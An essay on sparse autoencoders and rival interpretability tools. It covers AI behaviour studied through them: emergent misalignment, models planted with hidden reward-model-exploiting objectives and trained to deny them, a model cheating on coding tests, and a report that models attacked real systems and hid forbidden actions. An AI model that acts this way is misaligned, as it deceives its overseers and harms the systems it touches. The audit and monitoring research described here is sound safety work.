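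The comparison with the embedding's own coordinates is the most informative for judging the dictionary, because both versions use the same outcome labels. It resembles the comparison in *MIB* between masks on latents and masks on neurons, but here the latents won. One would expect sparse latents to have an advantage in producing hypotheses, which need descriptions that people can understand and test, whereas a mask in *MIB* only has to change the model's answer.

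A dictionary also has a statistical advantage if its SAE was trained on other data. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) treats that earlier training as the step that generates the hypotheses, and then applies formal tests to the new data. The number of candidates is therefore known before anyone looks at the outcomes. With 16,384 latents and a threshold of 5%, about 819 would pass by luck if none had any relation to the outcome. A threshold of

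0.05 / 16,384 ≈ 0.000003

keeps the chance of even one false discovery to at most 5%. A language model that reads the data and proposes a hypothesis has implicitly considered an unknown number of alternatives, so its proposals need testing on fresh data.

A statistically significant discovery isn't necessarily interesting. For example, in speeches to Congress, a latent for North Dakota might predict a speaker's party only because of who represents that state. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* points out that the second step works with any statistical model, so researchers can control for factors they already know about, such as the speaker's state.

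### Comparing two language models

The same approach can be used to look for differences between models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) passed the responses of several models through another model with an SAE and looked for latents that were active more often on one model's responses. For example, it found that Grok-4 asked users for more context 45.6 percentage points more often than GPT-5 did. Responses from GPT-OSS-120B contained corrupted characters 35.4 points more often than those from a Qwen model. Few people would think to test for corrupted characters, so this finding illustrates what discovery can add, although the corruption may have come from how the text was processed.

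Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested an adapted version of this method against a language model. Their baseline has a language model list the differences between each pair of responses, groups similar differences together, and summarises each group as a hypothesis. Both methods used the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A judge then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, using two measures:

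frequency = share of prompts on which the behaviour appears more strongly in one model's response

accuracy = share of those prompts on which it appears in the predicted model's response

Jiang and colleagues had used the difference in how often the two models show a behaviour, which combines the two measures:

difference = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

The difference alone doesn't show whether a behaviour is rare but reliably predicted, or common but predicted barely better than chance. One hypothesis about harmful advice was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4%, so its difference was 3.4 points. A behaviour that appeared on every prompt, but in the predicted model only 51.7% of the time, would have the same difference.

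The table shows some of the findings in the three comparisons.

| Models compared | Both methods | Language model only | SAE only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice | Much shorter answers; factual errors | Advice promoting aggressive growth |
| Gemma-2-9B before and after training to assume that the user is a woman | Shorter, poorer answers | Factual errors | Unusual patterns at the end of the text |
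| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables in the newer version | – | Explicit mention of more mathematical notation |

The two methods' hypotheses had similar accuracy and frequency, and a panel of language models rated them about equally interesting. The SAE's descriptions were narrower. For the Gemini models, the SAE reported more pipe and hyphen characters where the language model reported more tables. The SAE also missed that the misaligned Qwen model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68, which is hard to overlook when reading them. Neither method found the assumption about the user's gender, because the Gemma model never stated it in these responses.

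The result weakens the claim that SAEs have a special advantage at discovery. Neel Nanda co-authored both this study and the one by Jiang and colleagues, so the result doesn't come from researchers hostile to SAEs. It may differ from the HypotheSAEs result partly because this study used a stronger baseline, which reads every pair of responses before it looks for patterns. But the measures only cover the hypotheses that each method produced, so they can't show which method missed more of the real differences, except where the researchers had planted a difference.

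### Checking latents against physics

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied PolarBERT, a model that reads light pulses recorded by the IceCube detector in the Antarctic ice and estimates where a neutrino came from. They trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the 256 numbers the model uses to summarise each event, choosing its settings without physics labels. Because the events were simulated, they knew the right answers and could check the latents more objectively.

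A latent that seemed to match a concept had to predict it on new events, and still predict it after the researchers matched the events on five other quantities, including total charge and number of pulses. The strongest latent responded to bright events with few low-quality pulses. It had an AUROC of 0.91, or 0.79 after matching, and a similar latent passed the tests in three of four training runs. A latent for events dominated by low-quality pulses passed in only one run.

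The researchers had defined these concepts in advance. The SAE also produced latents they had not planned to look for. Some of these varied with the direction of the event, but none passed the matching test. So this study, which had unusually strict checks, confirmed no unplanned discoveries.

Other methods found much of the same information. The tenth principal component also tracked event quality and brightness, though it merged the clean and low-quality events that the SAE had separated. A linear probe predicted the model's error in direction with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the tests for that error. Probes also recovered measures of an event's shape that no latent captured.

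The SAE was more useful for testing how the model uses the information. Removing the strongest latent changed the average error in direction by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for unrelated latents that were active equally often. Replacing the whole activation with its average moved the estimate by 56°. The model therefore encoded which events were clean and bright but hardly used this to estimate direction.

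This led the researchers to train a second output that predicts the size of the error. Among the 20% of events with the lowest predicted error, the median error was 3.2°, compared with 20.2° when they selected events by the best single detector measurement. Interventions showed that this output did depend on the latent for clean, bright events. The new output is useful in practice, but it reads the full activation and doesn't need the SAE. The linear probe predicted the error well, which could have led the researchers to the same idea.

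### The persona latents

The best-known discovery made with an SAE is about emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to find out what this training had changed inside OpenAI's GPT-4o.

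They ran the model before and after the harmful training on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the behaviour, and ranked the latents by how much their average activity had increased. They then steered with each of the top 1,000, looking for latents that made the original model misbehave when turned up and made the misaligned models behave better when turned down. The ten strongest all ranked in the top 573, or the top 0.03% of the dictionary.

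The most effective feature was active on quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary training text, and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Several others responded to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters during its original training, and that training on bad answers makes some of them more prominent, so the model also takes on the rest of their behaviour.

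A researcher with labelled examples of malicious answers could have built a DiffMean direction that detected or steered misalignment. But the labels would not have included villains or sarcasm, which help explain the behaviour. Finding such unlabelled concepts is what defenders of SAEs mean by discovery, and the steering tests provide evidence that these concepts affect the behaviour.

Someone reading the models' output might have had a similar idea, though, because when Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. They also say that SAEs let them progress faster than simpler ways of finding directions, but this is one team's experience and not a measured comparison.

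The main persona latent may also give early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while misbehaviour appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The rise at 5% could be a false alarm, since those models still behaved well on the test. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks provides better evidence. It scored zero on the main misalignment test, but the latent was more active than before, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive.

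The researchers didn't know the explanation in advance, but they already had prompts that brought out the misbehaviour and a grader to detect it. They also ranked the latents using only the training data, without those prompts. The main persona latent and three sarcastic ones were still in the top 100, so someone reading 100 descriptions might have noticed them. But the steering tests depended on knowing what misbehaviour to look for.

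### Audits of models with planted faults

In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model and other teams try to find it. In a game that Sam Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025, the model had a hidden objective of exploiting the errors of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Three of the four teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and training-data analysis, but that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. The team that failed did not have those samples. Four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed.

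Anthropic researchers then gave the same task to AI agents, which can repeat it many times without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent working alone won 13% of the time, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Four independent attempts would do about as well if someone could recognise the right answer, since 1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43. Interpretability tools and a search over the training data were both key to winning.

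But the SAE's help depended on the text it had been trained on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the faulty model, which included invented documents about the errors of reward models. The agents failed with an SAE trained on text without those documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data, and an agent with access to that data could search it directly.

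One model is also a narrow basis for judging a tool. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 faulty versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, two ways of training the behaviour in, and two ways of training the model not to admit it. The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and in most conditions had one additional tool. It made 16 attempts at each model with each tool, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. Ewart had also co-written one of the 2023 papers that brought SAEs to language models.

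With chat alone, it won 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box tools, which don't look inside the model. In each, a second language model wrote many prompts and collected the responses:

- Having the faulty model continue raw text, without the usual chat format, raised success to 58.0%.
- Having it write the user's next message raised success to 53.2%.
- Forcing it to begin its answer with chosen words raised success to 51.6%.

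SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. Some other tools that use activations, including activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations), helped on the easiest models.

SAEs did help on one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with the SAE. A gap this large in the SAE's favour would arise by chance in less than 1% of such comparisons, but the researchers picked this example from 56 models. The agent's behaviour is better evidence that the SAE helped. The agent saw latents related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and uncovered the bias. However, on the same model it succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

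In another case, the agent failed to use a good clue from the SAE. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The SAE showed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have understood the clue, so the low score isn't entirely due to the SAE. But the same agent used the black-box tools much better, which is a good reason to prefer them for an agent like this one.

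### Natural language autoencoders

SAEs also have an unsupervised rival that looks inside the model. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), introduced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, has nearly the same training goal as an SAE. One copy of the model under study receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to a few hundred words. Another copy reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

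‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The trained NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in activations.

The method doesn't use concept labels, but it does use some supervision. The first copy wrote nonsense without initial training, so the researchers began by training both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text.

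The test of the NLA used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same kind of hidden objective as in the 2025 game. The model was first trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences of reward models, such as liking recipes that include chocolate. It was then trained to act on 47 of them and to hide why. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different combinations of four tools, which were conversation, an SAE, an NLA and a search over the training data. To win, an agent had to show that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors of reward models. The SAE and the NLA came from the same layer, and neither was trained on the invented documents.

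| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the NLA | Effect of the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents sometimes found the cause | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining data only | No gain, because search alone worked well | No reliable gain |
| All training data | More wins | No reliable gain |

Noqta (2026), a technology site, gives success rates of 12% to 15% for agents with the NLA and under 3% for the baselines. The baseline figure presumably describes agents that could not search the training data, with or without the SAE, since agents that had only the pretraining data to search found the invented documents almost immediately. Agents with all of the data did worse because they expected the fault to come from later training and mostly searched there.

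Even with the NLA, an agent without training data failed at least 85% of the time. But the SAEs' loss to the NLA counts more directly against them than any of their losses to DAS or DiffMean, because neither the NLA nor the SAEs had concept labels and the task was to discover something.

Several features of the comparison favoured the NLA. It started as a copy of the faulty model, which had been trained on the invented documents, while the SAE was trained only on generic text, in which reward-model errors are rare. Any auditor with access to the model's weights can also start from a copy, so this is a legitimate advantage for a user. But the NLA's descriptions may draw on what the copy learned in training instead of what the activation contains.

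The definition of a win also favored the NLA. The SAE failed this test because its latents pointed to the model's individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not to the general idea that explained them, reward-model bias. The NLA mainly helped agents connect a habit to that idea, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

Both tools also benefited from knowledge that a real auditor might not have. The researchers used a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned specific habits but not reward models. Without the earlier work, an auditor would have had to try several layers.

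NLA descriptions often include false details, such as the name of a book that the text never mentions, though their general themes are more reliable. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every activation in a text takes roughly 500 times as much computation as reading it. The researchers consider this impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens, whereas an SAE can run on far more text.

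Training costs differ less. The main stage of training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 accelerators, or 576 accelerator-hours. At $1.20 to $2 per accelerator-hour, that costs about $700 to $1,150. This is similar to the earlier estimate for an average Gemma Scope SAE, although that estimate comes from smaller models.

NLAs and SAEs can also be used together. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The researchers checked this by tracing the effects of SAE latents and found one for numbers ending in 91 that was already active on the original problem. They used the NLA to form the hypothesis and the SAE to help test it, which reverses the division of labour that Peng and colleagues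 propose.

### What case reports and benchmarks can each show

Some of the best evidence for discovery comes from single cases. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. In one such conversation, NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

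A case like this can show that a tool helped explain a fault nobody had planted, and other people can check the explanation without trusting the tool. Unlike a success rate, it can also show which clue led to which idea, as with the persona latents. But case reports usually omit the clues that didn't help, and they rarely show whether a method that took less work would have succeeded. For example, a search for training examples with mismatched languages might also have solved the Russian case.

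Benchmarks count the failures and give rival tools the same task, but they contain only faults that somebody thought to plant. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant faults may leave unusually clear traces inside a model, which would make these faults easier to find than those that arise by themselves. If so, the weak results for SAEs in *AuditBench* are even more disappointing.

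A benchmark also tests one way of using a tool. In *AuditBench*, the agent saw the latents that were most active in the faulty model on 50 generic prompts. Wang and colleagues instead ranked latents by how much their activity had increased from the original model, which removes everything the two models have in common. This may explain much of why the SAE did poorly in *AuditBench* when OpenAI succeeded. The original Llama model is public, so researchers could rerun the benchmark with latents ranked by their change in activity. They should also give the black-box tools access to the original model, because Kempf and colleagues found that a language model comparing the two models' answers did about as well as an SAE.

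## How laboratories have changed their investment since 2025

The best-known decision about SAEs came before most of this evidence. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs lower priority in March 2025, *AxBench* and the 113-dataset study were new, and *MIB* and *AuditBench* had not yet appeared.

### Google DeepMind in March 2025

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that they had become less excited about understanding and improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and would explore other areas, at least in the short term. In an earlier progress update, their team had listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic research on them. Smith and colleagues also speculated that the field as a whole was somewhat over-invested in SAEs.

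Disappointing results from the team's probes for harmful intent prompted the announcement, but the team wrote that those results alone would not have justified the change. It also cited the 113-dataset study by Kantamneni and colleagues, *AxBench*, and work by Farrell and colleagues on making a model unlearn things. The 113-dataset study was not independent of the team, since two team members, Nanda and Rajamanoharan, co-wrote it.

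Nanda gave a fuller list of reasons in the discussion under the post. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed. SAEs also had defects that researchers were only starting to notice. A latent for a general concept may not activate where a more specific latent covers the same text (absorption), a latent may represent a combination of features that the model keeps separate (composition), and many latents fail to activate on texts that fit their descriptions. The few successes seemed contrived to him or concerned only discovery. He added that the team disagreed about how much weight to give the harmful-intent result.

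The argument depends on how rare the successes were. Smith and colleagues accept that a single failure is weak evidence, because nobody knows which tasks suit SAEs. But they argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find a task on which they beat a good baseline. This is reasonable, though it assumes people had been trying the right tasks. Marks thought that interpretability researchers had chosen their tasks badly, and Nanda agreed that they could choose substantially better ones.

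Smith and colleagues still recommended SAEs for exploratory debugging, having just used them to find shortcuts in their own data. They wanted other researchers to work on specific defects rather than compete over reconstruction error, and they saw the Matryoshka design, which had reduced absorption and composition, as a good example. The team itself chose to work on other subjects, including models deliberately trained to deceive and differences between models.

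Rajamanoharan wrote in the discussion that he now regarded SAEs as a neat unsupervised technique, comparable to clustering, and no longer expected them to find the true directions a model uses. Marks replied that he had always treated them this way and had not realised how many people hoped for "enumerative safety", a plan that requires an exhaustive and accurate account of what a model computes. He agreed that the results were a serious disappointment for anyone with that hope.

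### Dictionaries at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic was expanding its work on dictionaries at about the same time. Its circuit-tracing studies of March 2025 used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. A transcoder's latents therefore stand in for a step of computation. In the cross-layer version, a latent can also contribute to the output of later blocks. Researchers use the latents to draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active latent affected the others and the answer on one prompt. The study of how Claude plans its rhymes was part of this work.

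Rajamanoharan liked the method in the circuit-tracing papers as a way to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour. He also noted that Anthropic's researchers accepted they might have to adjust the results by hand, and did not rely on having found a true set of units.

In July 2025, Anthropic called recent applications of SAEs to biological models "a promising path forward". OpenAI used an SAE with 2.1 million latents in 2025 to study emergent misalignment. Some of its researchers therefore found a large SAE worth using, but the study doesn't show how much the company planned to spend on more of them.

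Anthropic's researchers were still using dictionaries in 2026, alongside other tools. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) wrote that they routinely break activations down into dictionary features or probe directions, assemble these into attribution graphs and steer with them. The paper is about how to tell which features will steer, the problem that had hurt SAEs in *AxBench*. In *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) called SAEs a valuable tool and introduced a new kind, the turn-averaged SAE.

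But Anthropic was also developing replacements. One was the natural language autoencoder, which helped auditors where SAEs did not. Kantamneni led the work on it with two others, and Marks was a co-author, so the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues has authors from both sides of the 2025 argument about probing. Another was the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its layers, without needing a dictionary or concept labels. It averages the model's Jacobians, the matrices that describe how a small change to an activation would change later ones, and uses the average as a single linear map at each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by fitting separate maps to clusters of activations and combining them.

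### The pragmatic programme and Gemma Scope 2

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes a broader change at Google DeepMind. Over the previous year, its interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to "pragmatic interpretability". Under this approach, the team works directly on problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence go well, chooses those where its skills give it an advantage, and measures progress empirically.

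Nanda explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the day after the post came out. One influence on him was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when it was being tested. In that work, a simple difference between activations was useful even though the researchers were far from completely understanding the model. The method is much like DiffMean, one of the least compute-intensive alternatives to SAEs in the benchmarks.

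This pivot went well beyond SAEs, as Marks had suggested it should. In March he had argued that when a simple baseline beats an SAE, the lesson depends on the baseline. A loss to another interpretability method is evidence for that method over SAEs, while a loss to a baseline unrelated to interpretability mainly shows that the task didn't need interpretability. He put most linear probes in the second group, because a user who only wants a classifier never examines the direction the probe has learned. On this view, the harmful-intent result should have reduced enthusiasm for interpretability in general more than for SAEs in particular. Nanda replied that harmful intent matters in practice, so a loss on it still counts against SAEs. Both points can be true, but only Marks's gives a reason to reconsider the whole programme.

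In the same month, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Nine months earlier, the team had lowered the priority of SAE research, setting aside the search for better SAEs while recommending existing ones as tools. A public release supplies such tools, so it isn't evidence that the team had changed its mind about the benchmarks. It does suggest that the company still thought a new set worth producing, perhaps because many outside researchers would use it.

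### Cammarata's case for neurons

A more fundamental challenge to SAEs came from Goodfire, an interpretability company that had released SAEs itself. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had been wrong to think they needed to untangle neurons before studying them. The neurons he refers to are the hidden units inside MLP blocks, and each has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative.

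The field's famous example of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts, in an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shapes. He explains most other apparent mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related uses as it learns. In one language model, a neuron for "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the last stage might conclude that the neuron combined unrelated things. If most neurons are like this, researchers can study the network directly and have less need for an SAE's approximation of it.

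The table gives his estimates, including the figures for GPT-2 XL that the Hindustan Times reported.

| Model | Year of estimate | What he counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Interpretable neurons | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Poles with one main job | About 90% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Poles with two related jobs | About 7% |
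| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Poles not yet understood | 2–4% |

The two rows for GPT-2 XL concern the same network, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools or a different standard. It is far too large to be sampling error, which is about four percentage points either way for 500 neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter, thought the essay important but warned that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata himself says the figures depend on what counts as one thing and how many weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

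Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture, according to IBTimes UK (2026). He thought Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and several of the examples still looked like mixtures to him. He also doubted that the descriptions could ever be complete. The Hindustan Times illustrates this concern with a neuron for pointed objects that takes part in a plan to seize power whenever a neuron for socks is also active, a plan that correct descriptions of each neuron would not reveal.

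Researchers have since tested parts of the argument. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, found neurons to be sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, so whether it has one job depends on whether one looks at its output or at what activates it. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

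The results on sparsity are less encouraging for people who want to read a large model neuron by neuron. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active experts (the parts used for a given token) of one Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number grew about twentyfold. A full explanation of a single token therefore involves many more neurons in a larger model, even if each is easy to describe.

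### What this means for the comparison in MIB

Cammarata's essay and *MIB* use "neuron" to mean different things. Cammarata's neurons are the hidden units of MLP blocks, while those in *MIB* are coordinates of the residual stream. If neurons are already interpretable, an SAE has little to add. But *MIB*'s finding that masks on SAE latents usually did no better than masks on neurons doesn't show that this is true of Cammarata's neurons.

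An MLP block without its extra gates computes

W_out σ(W_in h)

where h comes from the residual stream and σ acts on each hidden unit separately. One can rotate the whole residual stream by a matrix R and undo the rotation in the weights, replacing W_in with W_in Rᵀ and W_out with R W_out. Apart from some details of normalisation, a model treated this way throughout gives the same answers, although every residual coordinate has changed. The same trick fails for the hidden units, because σ treats each of them individually. So there is a good reason to expect hidden units to mean something, and much less reason to expect it of residual coordinates.

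*MIB* is therefore not evidence for Cammarata's view. It shows that SAE latents usually failed to beat coordinates that there is no particular reason to think are meaningful, which is a worse result for SAEs than losing to interpretable neurons would be. It may also show that a learned mask can work well with almost any coordinates, as the experiments with random dictionaries suggest. To test Cammarata's view, one could run *MIB*'s masks on the hidden units of an MLP and on the latents of a transcoder for the same block.

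Even if he is right about hidden units, the residual stream may still need a dictionary. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons that write to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, or 192 neurons per dimension. Their output directions must therefore overlap, even if each neuron has a clear meaning. One could use these output directions as the dictionary, which would need no training. Nobody has yet compared such a dictionary with an SAE on the benchmarks discussed here.

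Commercial interest in this line of work has grown quickly. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. The talks suggest where money might go, but they don't show that OpenAI has decided to spend less on SAEs.

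### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's team had also moved away from its long-term goal. That goal was to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team had mainly used SAEs and transcoders to find the components. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models think at other levels of detail.

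Lindsey's reasons mostly concern problems that have become urgent. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to understand the reasoning behind these actions. Reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. These developments make tools that look inside a model more valuable, whether or not an SAE beats a probe at classifying text by topic.

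Lindsey also acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to produce, while translating activations into text is going better. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such text tools in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This will probably leave less effort for dictionaries, which compete with text-based tools for the same work, though an SAE could still serve the new goals Lindsey announced.

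Google DeepMind and Anthropic reached similar positions for different reasons. Benchmark-style comparisons, both in-house and external, directly influenced Google DeepMind. Anthropic kept working on dictionaries for more than a year and a half after those comparisons came out, then changed its goals when incidents made other work more pressing. Peng and colleagues are right that the negative results contributed to Google DeepMind's decision, but those results explain much less of Anthropic's change.

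### From benchmark losses to budgets

The money laboratories have already spent on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is no reason to train more or to stop using existing ones. Using a publicly released SAE costs almost nothing, so even an occasional useful clue makes it worthwhile, but a new one must be useful enough to justify the expense of training it.

For named concepts, it probably can't. By the earlier estimates, an average Gemma Scope SAE cost $500 to $900 to train, while a DiffMean direction cost at most half a cent, including its labels. The number of concepts at which the SAE becomes cheaper is at least

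$500 / $0.005 = 100,000

and up to 180,000 at the higher price, even if naming its latents were free. Few users will ever need that many. The argument that one dictionary can answer many questions works better for discovery, where the alternative is a researcher's time. If an hour of that time costs $100, an SAE that saves nine hours over its lifetime has paid for itself.

An SAE's useful lifetime depends on who uses it. Each SAE is made for one layer of one model, and laboratories replace their models every few months. Fine-tuning an old SAE on new data takes less compute than training a new one, but it wasn't enough for the harmful-intent probes. Academic researchers were still using the original Gemma Scope in 2026, two years after its release. This could explain why a company would publish a large set of SAEs while its own team worked on something else.

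Compute was probably not the main expense. All of Gemma Scope took an estimated $210,000 to $350,000 of compute, and a year's work by the eight people who wrote the March post would almost certainly cost more. So the decision was mostly about what those eight people should do next. They could make it without showing that SAEs are useless, as long as they expected more from other projects than from another attempt to improve SAEs, which many groups were already working on.

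The evidence supports that expectation fairly well. Newer SAE designs were not clearly better for probing, and the tests for comparing them are often too noisy to guide improvements. The case grew stronger when black-box tools and natural language autoencoders later beat SAEs at auditing, the kind of task for which Smith and colleagues had still considered SAEs promising. Rajamanoharan had already questioned in March 2025 whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need only limited access to a model and no large upfront investment.

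### The case for continuing

Marks argued for SAEs on grounds that benchmarks with clean labels can't test. He attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding unanticipated problems. He thought most of the value lies in controlling model behaviors that no available data isolates. For example, a model might give the answer people believe is correct instead of its own best answer. The two answers are the same whenever people are right or the model makes the same mistake. Training a probe to distinguish them requires examples where they differ, and people may be unable to provide any on difficult questions.

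Marks's example is a classifier trained on gender-biased biographies like those in the SCR test. He and his colleagues had people read the latents that the classifier relied on and remove those related to gender. This required no labelled examples that separated gender from profession, which DiffMean and DAS would have needed to learn the difference. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that this made the experiment less impressive, but word deletion would not help with a model that flatters its users' beliefs. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise in practice, since a laboratory willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could collect better data instead. That is a good reply for gender and professions, but a weaker one for questions on which nobody knows the right answer.

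The synthetic experiments also give some reason to think that better SAEs are possible, since TopK succeeded on data where three other designs failed, although only when all features were equally common. The Matryoshka SAE made real progress on absorption with a small change to the training loss. Smith and colleagues recommended this kind of work, in which researchers explain a known defect and then test a remedy. They also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs with much less compute, even at some loss of quality. A rough dictionary trained this way makes sense for anyone who wants hypotheses and no longer expects to find a model's true units.

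A reader of the March post suggested a better test for such work, which is to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it. The harmful-intent probes had to match people's labels, but a model may represent harm slightly differently than people do. An SAE that found the model's representation would score lower wherever it disagreed with the labels. A linear probe could train on refusals too and might still beat the SAE, but the test would no longer penalize the SAE for representing the model accurately.

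Another argument for continuing is that black-box methods, which can be used to answer many questions about models today, may become less adequate, as Rajamanoharan expects. Lindsey's observations about unwritten reasoning suggest that this has begun. This is a strong argument for funding methods that examine the inside of models, but SAEs have to compete for that funding with natural language autoencoders, lenses and neurons. The best argument for funding SAEs is that they are cheap to run over large amounts of text and can be used to check the other tools' results.

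SAEs have fewer substitutes outside language. Most of the methods that outperformed them in audits, including conversations with the model, prepared openings for its answers and natural language autoencoders, require a model that can read and write. Researchers can't ask a protein model why it predicted a certain fold, and biologists often have no list of concepts from which to build probes. They can still use principal components and clustering, and the neutrino study suggests that SAE latents may not hold up under careful checks. Even so, losses on *AxBench* give a laboratory that studies proteins or cells little reason to make the decision Google DeepMind made in March 2025.
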